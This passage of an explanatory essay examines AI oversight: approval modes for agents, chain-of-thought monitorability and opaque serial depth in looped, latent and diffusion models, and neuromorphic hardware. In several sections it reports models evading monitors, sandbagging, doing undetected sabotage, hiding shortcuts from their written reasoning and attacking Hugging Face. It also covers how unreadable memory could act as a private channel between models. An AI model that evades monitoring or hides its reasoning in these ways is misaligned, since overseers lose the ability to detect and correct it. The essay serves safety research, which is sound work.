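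Waymo's remote assistants don't drive the cars because their commands would arrive too late. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions and the assistant takes a second to react, a car at 50 kilometres per hour will travel 18 to 21 metres before a command to brake reaches it. The assistants instead respond to requests for help from the cars, which can reject their advice. Some American staff can also move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour, which is the closest they come to remote driving. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), nobody has used this option outside training.

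Having people help only when the system asks requires few people, but it works only if the system recognises that it needs help. A car that confidently misreads a situation won't ask for it. Google has started to test this ability in robots. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model supervising a robot asks for human help when it is uncertain.

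People can also approve work before it starts, by agreeing to a plan or setting a budget and a list of permitted actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They seem to read plans more critically, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as design choices unrelated to safety.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an imaginary agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of electric vehicles. The agent can read sensor data and run simulations freely, but it can send vehicles only reversible commands within fixed limits, such as reducing power. If any check fails, it sends nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. This kind of approval suits a robot or a downloaded agent better than the other kinds, because it needs neither a person nor a company server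 at the moment of action. It does need a local mechanism to enforce the limits, and the limits must cover the means as well as the goal. Otherwise the agent has to guess what the approval covers, and Anthropic's checking model made most of its mistakes on that judgment.

### Will most systems stay hosted and supervised anyway?

One can reasonably argue that these problems will affect only a small part of the market. Companies can charge for a hosted model more easily than for one they give away, and customers still pay for the best models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Hosting may also help closed models stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain an advantage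 by training directly on users' feedback.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much work the models do, however, because open models are much cheaper. By August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had downloadable weights. This traffic still goes through somebody's servers, so it is stronger evidence that developers are losing control of how people use their models than that hosting is disappearing. Downloads are more direct evidence about hosting. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads by March 2026, though one project may download the same model many times.

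The prediction that systems will stay supervised looks weaker, at least if supervision means that a person approves each action. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from differences in their work, but the figures give Anthropic little reason to make manual approval the default again.

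For robots, commercial pressure favours hosting only where a network is fast and reliable enough, and Parada says many robotic applications have to work without one. Even if most software stays hosted, people whose requests a hosted service would refuse have the strongest reason to run their own copy, so they will be overrepresented among those who do.

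## What if the model's reasoning is no longer written in words?

Even a company that keeps its model on its own servers and stores every record may become unable to tell how the model reaches its decisions. Today's leading models write out most of their longer reasoning in words, which monitors can read. Several newer designs would let a model do more of that reasoning in vectors of numbers, which nobody can read directly.

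### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model processes text as word fragments, or tokens. To produce the next token, it passes vectors up through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. What the upper layers compute can reach the lower layers only through the token the model produces, which is added to the text it processes next.

Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network with 100 layers can do about one step per layer. The network can't finish in one pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times, and a monitor can read those notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argued that hard tasks therefore force a model to write out its reasoning.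 It also called this opportunity for monitoring fragile. The opportunity depends on the network's design and doesn't cover problems short enough to solve in a single pass.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation it can carry out without passing through anything readable. Because layers differ, counting them gives only a rough estimate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten steps.

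The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, with a size limit to rule out a huge table of precomputed answers. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for ordinary language models:

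depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in each internal vector and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Ordinary scaling therefore raises the depth slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

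Changing the design can raise it much faster. Counted in layers, which is simpler, the same 100-layer network would compare as follows:

| Design | What returns to the lower layers unread | Layers between readable points | Use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Nothing | 100 | Nearly all |
| Looped layers, 32 loops | The result of each loop | 3,200 | GPT-6 Astra, reportedly, with few loops |
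| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | The final vector of each pass | 100,000 | None announced |
| Diffusion, 48 rounds | A vector for each position in the text | 4,800, or 100 if the vectors are readable | None announced |
| Unreadable memory | Vectors stored from earlier work | No limit | None announced |

All these figures depend on a judgment about what is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the material alone, and whether training taught the model to make that material resemble human writing.

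### Looped layers

A looped model sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it does more computation with the same weights. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

The research model Huginn trained with up to 32 loops and ran with 64, according to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Bigger models seem to use fewer loops. In the essay's literature summary, the largest looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and uses only two. An AI wrote that summary, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers, so the summary is weak evidence that using many loops isn't worthwhile in large models.

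In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

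Raschka points out that looping doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A model that does more in each pass may need to write less, but making an ordinary model larger has the same effect. Depth is easier to increase in a looped model, however. An ordinary network's depth is fixed once it has been built, whereas a developer might train a looped model with little compute, using a few loops, and later run it with many more. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, compares the number of loops to a dial and says that Pachocki's statement doesn't settle whether Astra has one.

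### Latent reasoning and diffusion

Latent reasoning goes further than looping, because the model feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Meta's COCONUT did this in 2024, and a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer can pass such vectors along throughout a text.

Reasoning in vectors instead of words is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token. A vector of 8,192 values at 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17. A model would use only part of that capacity, but it could, for instance, keep several possible answers open at once, whereas a written sentence would commit it to one. Sheffield and colleagues calculated that even fairly small latent-reasoning models would be far deeper than the largest open model that reasons in words. Their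 examples were hypothetical, so the calculation shows how much such models could hide and isn't evidence that they would outperform today's models.

A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it in rounds. Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, and after each round it passes on a draft and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 over 48 rounds, 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model Google adapted to make it. These figures come from an automatic calculator that overestimates, so they are not comparable with the 17,000 above. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts the depth to about a third.

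Engels and colleagues then tested whether the vectors held information that words could not. They reduced each vector to a mixture of its eight most likely tokens, and the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Under a similar restriction, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at words in or near that position in the final text. If those tokens count as readable, DiffusionGemma is only 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4. Its written output was also about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

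This finding is encouraging, but it covers only one model. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards the model's representations of words, and Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy training on results alone, could make the vectors much harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because nothing in its training tied the vectors to ordinary meanings. Readable drafts may also explain less than a written argument. DiffusionGemma can settle a later word first and then change an earlier one to fit, so the order of the text may not match the order of the reasoning.

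### Unreadable memory and silent planning

The memories that ChatGPT and Claude keep are text, so they add nothing to opaque depth. But if a model can read a memory made of vectors, work on what it finds and store the result, the chain of unread computation can lengthen every time someone uses the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the network does not limit the length of this chain. Counting writes to memory would give a limit, but probably one too high to be reassuring.

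Learning through the weights is harder to classify. Sheffield and colleagues count weight changes that happen while a model is working on an answer, but not training between sessions, such as Cursor's updates every few hours. Excluding this training makes sense for a measure of reasoning, since otherwise every trained model would have an enormous depth. But it means a low depth is no evidence that people can read what a system has learned.

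Unreadable memory would also make it harder to use a second copy of a model as a monitor. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that if both copies share the memory, it could serve as a private channel between them, but if the monitor has no access to it, the monitor has less information than the model it is checking.

Some planners don't need text. They try out possible actions in a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, then score the predicted results and choose the best action. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess and Go this way, and its internal states did not have to resemble positions on a board. A planner that looks 50 moves ahead with a 20-layer world model runs through 1,000 layers in sequence before it does anything visible. Such depth is probably unavoidable, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that under widely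 believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve planning problems in general.

People can still see which action the planner chose, and engineers can sometimes train a decoder to turn its predictions into pictures. The pictures would show what the planner predicted, but perhaps not why it ranked one outcome above another. This kind of planning suits robots, which need to predict movements more than sentences, but no leading language model is publicly known to use it.

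### How far written reasoning can be trusted now

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer). Training can reduce coverage while the text remains legible.

Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. If the reasoning included 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks before the penalty and 10 afterwards, the model may have stopped taking the other 20 or only stopped writing about them, and the written reasoning alone won't show which.

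Google avoids training its models against its monitors for this reason, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Even so, thezvi says that Argon can often get past a monitor when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. The argument from depth predicts this loss, since a model that hides its working has to do without some of it.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught and sometimes carry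 out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

The company also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less of it down.

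The cause of the decline is uncertain. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed significantly. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Both could be right, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

Written reasoning is still very useful. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

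### Agreements to keep reasoning readable

Sheffield and colleagues want companies to track and publish the opaque depth of their models. A company can calculate it from the design before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

An agreement would have to withstand commercial pressure. Loops save computing power, and Kahn notes that hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's outputs. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a model whose design is secret, so they would need either the right to inspect it or to trust the company's figure. The standard would also have to cover the greatest depth at which a model could usefully run, because otherwise a company could comply at launch and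 increase the depth later.

Nobody has established what the limit should be. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations between readable points. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per pass, so it could loop 250 times between readable points and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute reports that experts in circuit complexity say a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. Some evidence supports this. The essay on Astra cites an experiment with open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without writing anything down, though the essay's author is not very confident in the exact figure.

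Even a strict limit on depth would preserve only the model's need to write out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues' definition still counts a chain of thought as readable if it turns to gibberish during training, because they wanted a measure that companies could apply in advance. A model could also meet any limit on depth and still learn to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. An agreement would therefore need rules about training as well.

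### Translating activations into words

If models stop writing their reasoning down, researchers might translate their activations, the values inside the network as it runs, into words. DiffusionGemma is the best case so far, because its vectors already lay close to words. The natural language autoencoder is a more general tool. Researchers retrain one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and use a second network to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the text must contain.

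A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean. Two networks trained together could develop a private code in which a sentence about gardening stands for something else. Sheffield and colleagues raise this problem for a model that reasons by passing such descriptions to itself, and they don't count the descriptions as readable. The risk is smaller when a researcher uses the tool only to inspect a finished model, because a misleading translation then does nothing to improve the model's performance. But the researcher still needs to check the description independently, such as by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as expected from the description.

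Translators may also need rebuilding for each kind of system. Linear probes, a much simpler tool, gave weaker readings of harmful intent after language models went through robot training. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that reading activations can fully replace written reasoning, and expect this method to become less effective as models grow. That is a forecast by researchers who favour keeping written reasoning, but giving it up before a replacement exists would be imprudent.

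### Watching actions instead

A monitor can ignore the reasoning and judge only what the system does. Claude Code's automatic check already works this way, while Google monitors both actions and reasoning. Most of what an action monitor needs is still available after the architecture changes, because a deleted file looks the same whether the agent planned the deletion in English or in vectors.

Such a monitor loses advance warning and information about motive. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which monitors that could read the reasoning strongly outperformed those that could not. The gap matters most for behaviour that involves no suspicious action. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its answers look like those of a weaker model, and only its reasoning might reveal that it is underperforming on purpose.

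Developers could also try to show that a model is too weak to do serious damage without writing its plans down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires evaluators to establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single passes alone before anyone relies on its written reasoning. Evaluators can test an ordinary model once, on its frozen weights. The result would apply to a looped model only up to the number of loops they tested, and to a model with an unreadable memory only with the memory it had during the test.

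## What would neuromorphic hardware change?

A model that keeps its memory in unreadable vectors is still a file of numbers, so its developer can copy it, test the copy in a sandbox and go back to an earlier version. This is impossible on some neuromorphic hardware, because what a system learns on one chip works only on that chip. Networks on other, digital neuromorphic chips are easy to copy, but their behaviour changes in jumps, which makes it harder to prove anything about them.

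### A neuron that fires

A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number that rises or falls gradually with its inputs. A spiking neuron accumulates charge and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, when the charge reaches a threshold. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) gives the rule for the common "leaky" version:

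new charge = *r* × old charge + weighted sum of incoming spikes

The neuron keeps a fraction *r* of its charge from one time step to the next. The charge can't fall below zero, and it returns to zero after a spike.

Suppose a neuron keeps 90 per cent of its charge at each step, then gains 0.3, and fires when its charge reaches 1. Its charge goes 0.30, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, so it fires on step four. With a gain of 0.25, its charge is only 0.86 at step four, and it fires on step five.

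The neuron's spike timing changes in jumps as the gain increases. Every gain from 0.291 to 0.36 makes the neuron fire on step four. At 0.290, its charge on that step is only 0.997, so it fires on step five instead. Over 100 steps, lowering the gain from 0.291 to 0.290 cuts the number of spikes from 25 to 20. At a gain of 0.101, the neuron first fires after 44 steps, and at 0.1 it never fires.

Most small weight changes therefore have no effect on the neuron's timing, and a few shift it by a whole step. This is a problem for tools that rely on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a weight or activation changes slightly. The gradient of this neuron's timing is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Engineers often train spiking networks by substituting a smooth curve for the jump, but an interpretability tool that does the same describes the curve rather than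 the neuron. Linear probes read activations at one moment, so they may miss information carried by the order of spikes over many steps.

In a large network, the jumps of many neurons may average out, so the output changes more smoothly than any single neuron does. That would help with ordinary performance, but we can't assume it in a proof.

### Proofs about spiking networks

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every permitted input. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, give two reasons why this is harder for spiking networks. First, the input is a train of spikes, which adds a time dimension. Second, firing is all or nothing, whereas many existing tools assume units with a piecewise linear response.

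Researchers have adapted some of those tools. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) calculates the highest and lowest charge each neuron could have, layer by layer and step by step. The neuron above shows how such bounds can widen. If its gain is between 0.29 and 0.30, its charge on step four is between 0.997 and 1.03. It may or may not fire, so the bounds afterwards have to allow for both no charge and almost a full one.

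Exact methods follow every state the network could reach. Zandian Jazi and colleagues counted these states for tiny networks whose neurons fire with a certain probability, with and without a recovery period after each spike:

| Network | With recovery period | Without recovery period | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Chain of two | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| Chain of three | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
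| Chain of four | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |
| Diamond of five | Out of memory | 1,511 | 98 |

The last column comes from rounding each weight to a whole number from −3 to 3. This makes larger networks manageable, though Zandian Jazi and colleagues still estimate a limit of about eight neurons in a chain with recovery periods. Rounding can also change what the network does. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 80 should fire on a single input of weight 80, but its rounded version does not. The method is designed to err towards not firing in borderline cases, which is safer for a neuron that starts a motor but more dangerous for one that raises an alarm.

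Larger networks can be verified if the neurons are simpler and the property is modest. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted five ordinary networks that control pendulums or a car's cruise control into spiking ones. They then checked whether each spiking version kept its output within the range calculated for the original, and proved that two did. The proof for the smaller of the two, which has ten hidden neurons, took 0.07 seconds.

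The other three met the accuracy target for matching their originals, yet went outside the range at every permitted number of time steps. One was a pendulum controller with 50 hidden neurons, whose output was supposed to stay below −0.543. At 20 time steps its average squared error was only 0.001, but its output could still reach about −0.510. Calculating its output range took 0.19 seconds at four time steps and 9,963 seconds, nearly three hours, at 20. A safety result for a network may therefore not hold after a conversion, even if engineers intended to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The two successful proofs also cover only one control decision, and Gupta and colleagues leave the pendulum's motion over many decisions to later work.

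Restricting when neurons can spike can make proofs easier by leaving fewer inputs to check. Ten input neurons and five time steps give 50 slots where a spike can occur. If each neuron may spike at any step, an attacker who can flip up to three slots has 20,876 possible inputs, counting the unaltered one. If each neuron spikes exactly once, earlier for a stronger signal, and the attacker can shift spikes by up to three steps in total, there are at most 1,561. Seong and colleagues use this second scheme. Their general-purpose solver's running time still grew exponentially with the number of time steps, so they also wrote a direct search for counterexamples.

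*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) proposes simulating large networks instead of proving properties about them. It suggests, as future work, proving that small circuits respond reliably and using those proofs to derive guarantees about larger networks.

Spiking may help against attacks that alter an image slightly to fool a network. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) found that spiking networks stayed more accurate than ordinary ones under gradient-based attacks. It attributes this to the conversion of images into spikes and the leak in the neurons. Spiking networks lack gradients, so the advantage may be smaller against an attacker who doesn't need them.

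### Learning on the chip

The usual training method, backpropagation, measures the error at a network's output and carries it back through every layer. Brain-inspired chips often use local rules, under which a connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives shortly after. A simple form of the strengthening is

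change in weight = *A* × e^(−Δ*t*/τ)

where Δ*t* is the gap between the two events, *A* is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With *A* = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds adds about 0.006 and a gap of 40 adds about 0.001. Even the smaller change could move the neuron above from firing on step five to firing on step four. The new timing then affects the next change in weight.

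This rule does not depend on whether the network did something useful or harmful. Designers can add a reward signal, or use a local rule that includes a target. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) describe one such local rule, equilibrium propagation, in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. The circuit first settles with its outputs free, then settles again with its outputs nudged towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states at its own location. The developer still chooses the target, but screening the weight changes before they take effect would need extra circuitry.

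Some neuromorphic chips can already learn on the device. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists this as a feature of Intel's research chip Loihi 2 and of Akida, a commercial design for wearables that runs on milliwatts. Such a device could keep learning without a connection to its maker. Whether it would stop refusing harmful requests while learning, as ordinary models have in experiments, is conjecture, because these chips usually run small recognition systems, which have no refusal behavior.

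### When learning dies with the hardware

A digital neuromorphic chip stores each weight as an exact number. Loihi 2 holds up to 120 million connections, so a copy of its weights would take up to 120 megabytes at one byte each. The copy also has to include the neurons' charges, since a neuron with a charge of 0.81 may fire at the next step, while an empty one needs four steps. With both the weights and the charges, an identical chip can resume from the same point, so developers can still use sandboxes and rollback.

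Analogue chips store a weight as a physical property, such as how easily a component conducts electricity. The voltage across the component represents the input and the current through it gives the product of the input and the weight, so the chip uses no energy fetching the weight from memory. But no two components are exactly alike. If a neuron should gain 0.30 at each step and its component delivers 4 per cent less, it gains 0.288 and fires a step late. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) points out that these mismatches accumulate, which makes the behaviour of a large analogue circuit very hard to predict by analysis.

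A network that learns on its own device can work around the device's faults, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, but it then suits only that device. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this "mortal computation" in 2022, because what the system has learned "dies with the hardware". Kleiner (2024) quotes Hinton in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* and suggests two ways to read the idea. It may mean an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, which would already be a problem for safety engineers, or one that goes beyond what standard digital programs do.

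A test on one device would be only indirect evidence about another. Engineers would have to run about 3,000 tests without a failure on each device to show, by the 3/*n* rule, that it fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. A fleet of 10,000 devices would need about 30 million tests.

The results would also go out of date even if the device learned nothing new. Ulmann and colleagues note that analogue weights may drift during operation, so operators have to retrain or recalibrate the device periodically. Strictly speaking, such a device never has frozen weights, and each recalibration produces a version that nobody has tested.

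Engineers could restore an old version only approximately, because a device with aged components behaves differently under last year's settings. They could train a replacement device to imitate the old one, but imitation is least reliable for rare inputs, which may include the most dangerous requests. An auditor would also learn less from inspecting the weights without knowing how each component departs from its design, and couldn't run an exact copy to check a prediction.

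Mortality has some advantages for safety. Nobody could steal such a model by copying a file, and the model couldn't copy itself to another server. Robots with individually trained chips might also be less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, though they would still share many mistakes if their makers started from the same network.

Device variation and drift are established facts, but a dangerous AI that exists only on one analogue machine is conjecture. AI companies have a strong reason not to build one, because they make their money by selling copies of one model. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), this kind of system would save a lot of energy but could not be copied to millions of devices. The technology is also far behind. Ulmann and colleagues describe a proposed analogue design for part of a language model that handles text about as well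 as GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

### How far the field has got

The largest neuromorphic machines are digital. Hala Point, which has been at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States since 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections and draws at most 2,600 watts. China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts. SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, instead simulates spiking neurons in software on large numbers of small conventional processors.

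These counts are a poor measure of ability. According to Patel and Singh, no neuromorphic chip can run a language model of frontier size, and the training methods and software are immature. They say the largest spiking language models are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of today's deployed models. Their range omits SpikingBrain1.0-76B, a partly brain-inspired Chinese model with 76 billion weights, about a thirteenth the size of a trillion-weight model.

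In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller successor to SpikingBrain. They converted Qwen3-4B, a small conventional model, into a model with 5 billion weights that kept over 95 per cent of Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests. They trained it on ordinary graphics chips, which can also run it. In a simulation of neuromorphic hardware, coding its activations as spikes cut power use by 46 to 48 per cent compared with standard 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the processing then consists of additions triggered by spikes, which would complicate laws that rely on counting computation.

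Pan and colleagues, among others, make such models trainable by simplifying the neurons, for example by removing the abrupt reset after a spike. The simplified neurons may avoid some of the timing jumps that make small spiking networks hard to verify. The conversion should still have its own safety tests, because a high average score doesn't show that the converted model refuses everything the original refused. The pendulum controller similarly left its range despite a small average error.

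### Low-power monitors and brain-like AI

The best safety use for neuromorphic hardware may be a small monitor on a robot. It could watch continuously for a hand near the gripper without a server and with little battery power. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a vision chip called Speck that uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical tasks. At 15 milliwatts, a 10-watt-hour battery would run the chip for almost four weeks. The same paper cites a language model that ran on several Loihi 2 chips and used as little as a tenth of the energy of graphics chips made for small devices.

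A monitor of this kind might also be small enough to verify. But these power figures come from general vision and language tasks, so they don't show how reliably such a chip would detect danger. A spiking monitor that sends nothing may have detected no hazard or may have broken down, so it would need to send a regular signal that it is working.

A more ambitious hope is that AI modelled on the brain would be safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. It examines several approaches, including copying the brain's representations and architecture, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks.

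The last of these could be useful soonest, because neuroscientists have spent decades working out what spikes mean in networks they can't copy or fully inspect. The case for imitating the brain is weaker. People lie and seek power, and a system trained to resemble them might do the same unless researchers can separate the traits they want from the rest. Imitating the brain also doesn't require a neuromorphic chip, since ordinary hardware can run a brain-like model. SpikingBrain2.0 inherits most of its abilities from a conventional language model.

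## Which present safety research would carry over to a different kind of AI?

If AI modelled on the brain replaced today's language models, some safety methods would stop working and others would need only small changes. Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on designs that nobody has built yet. Google DeepMind plans for AI that resembles today's, while Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects the most powerful systems to learn differently.

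### Planning for more of the same

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. They assume that the current paradigm will continue, mainly because they consider it the most plausible route to highly capable AI. Another reason is that they find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers can quickly apply to existing systems. They also think that nobody can plan safeguards without some idea of how developers will build the AI.

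They define the paradigm broadly, as relying on large amounts of computing power and data, learning and search to turn these into abilities, and steadily better algorithms. It also includes agents and the tools they use. Looped models, diffusion models and vision-language-action models (VLAs) would all fit this definition. Their two examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds. Their assumption could therefore stay true while a new design broke a particular safeguard. For example, a model that reasons in vectors still learns from large amounts of data, but its reasoning contains no text for a monitor to read.

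Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could fail. One is that progress stalls, which would make much of their plan irrelevant but would also remove most of the danger. They think a stall before 2030 is unlikely. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly elevenfold each year.

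The assumption would also fail if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues answer that any rival would start far behind, because companies have committed their money, chips and engineers to the current approach. Companies have little reason to fund riskier approaches while the current one keeps producing progress, and Shah and colleagues knew of no alternative that came close to matching it. They concede that rising costs would make a cheaper alternative more attractive, and that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate after a shift.

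These good reasons to doubt a sudden switch hardly apply to gradual change. A company can add loops to a language model and keep the same chips and engineers. Shah and colleagues also postponed work on goal drift, where a model's reasoning during use changes its aims. They thought such reasoning was still far too weak, partly because current architectures limit how many steps a model can take in sequence. Designs with greater opaque serial depth would relax that limit.

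### What would carry over

Research on language models could stay useful even if another kind of AI replaces them. Behavioural tests don't depend on how a system works inside, so an evaluator can give any system a chance to cheat or deceive and record what it does. The software that runs these tests and searches the results could also stay much the same.

Existing safety tests are easiest to reuse if the new system reads and writes text. Researchers testing robots had to build new scenes, and a system that keeps learning needs tests throughout its learning. The design of a test is therefore likely to carry over better than its questions. For instance, comparing two scenes that differ only in the hazard would be useful for testing almost any robot.

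Researchers could also repeat many current experiments on a new kind of AI, provided they can train it. For example, they now train language models to have a hidden aim and test whether auditors can find it, or give models tasks that reward cheating and test whether the dishonesty spreads. The results might differ, but researchers would already know which questions to ask.

Some methods for looking inside models may carry over too. Sparse autoencoders rely on only a few of a model's features being active at once. A capable system of any design needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, so these autoencoders could work on systems that have little else in common with language models.

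Language models may also help indirectly by writing code for their successors, testing them and monitoring them. Shah and colleagues use the term "bootstrapping" for a version of this in which already aligned AI helps to align the next generation, eventually better than people could. They point out that this requires a model that really is aligned. Safeguards that only stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm would not make it do good research, and sabotage is hard to detect in research that is hard to check.

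There are several reasons to doubt that present safety research would help make a different kind of AI safe. Methods that rely on written reasoning would transfer badly. The new system might also generalise differently from its training, so a test that reliably identifies flattery in language models might not work on it. Flaws that researchers deliberately train into the system might be unlike those that arise on their own. Better-aligned language models would also help careless developers build new systems faster. The case for carrying over present research is strongest for a successor about as capable as today's models, and much weaker for one far beyond them.

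### The case for preparing for brain-like AI

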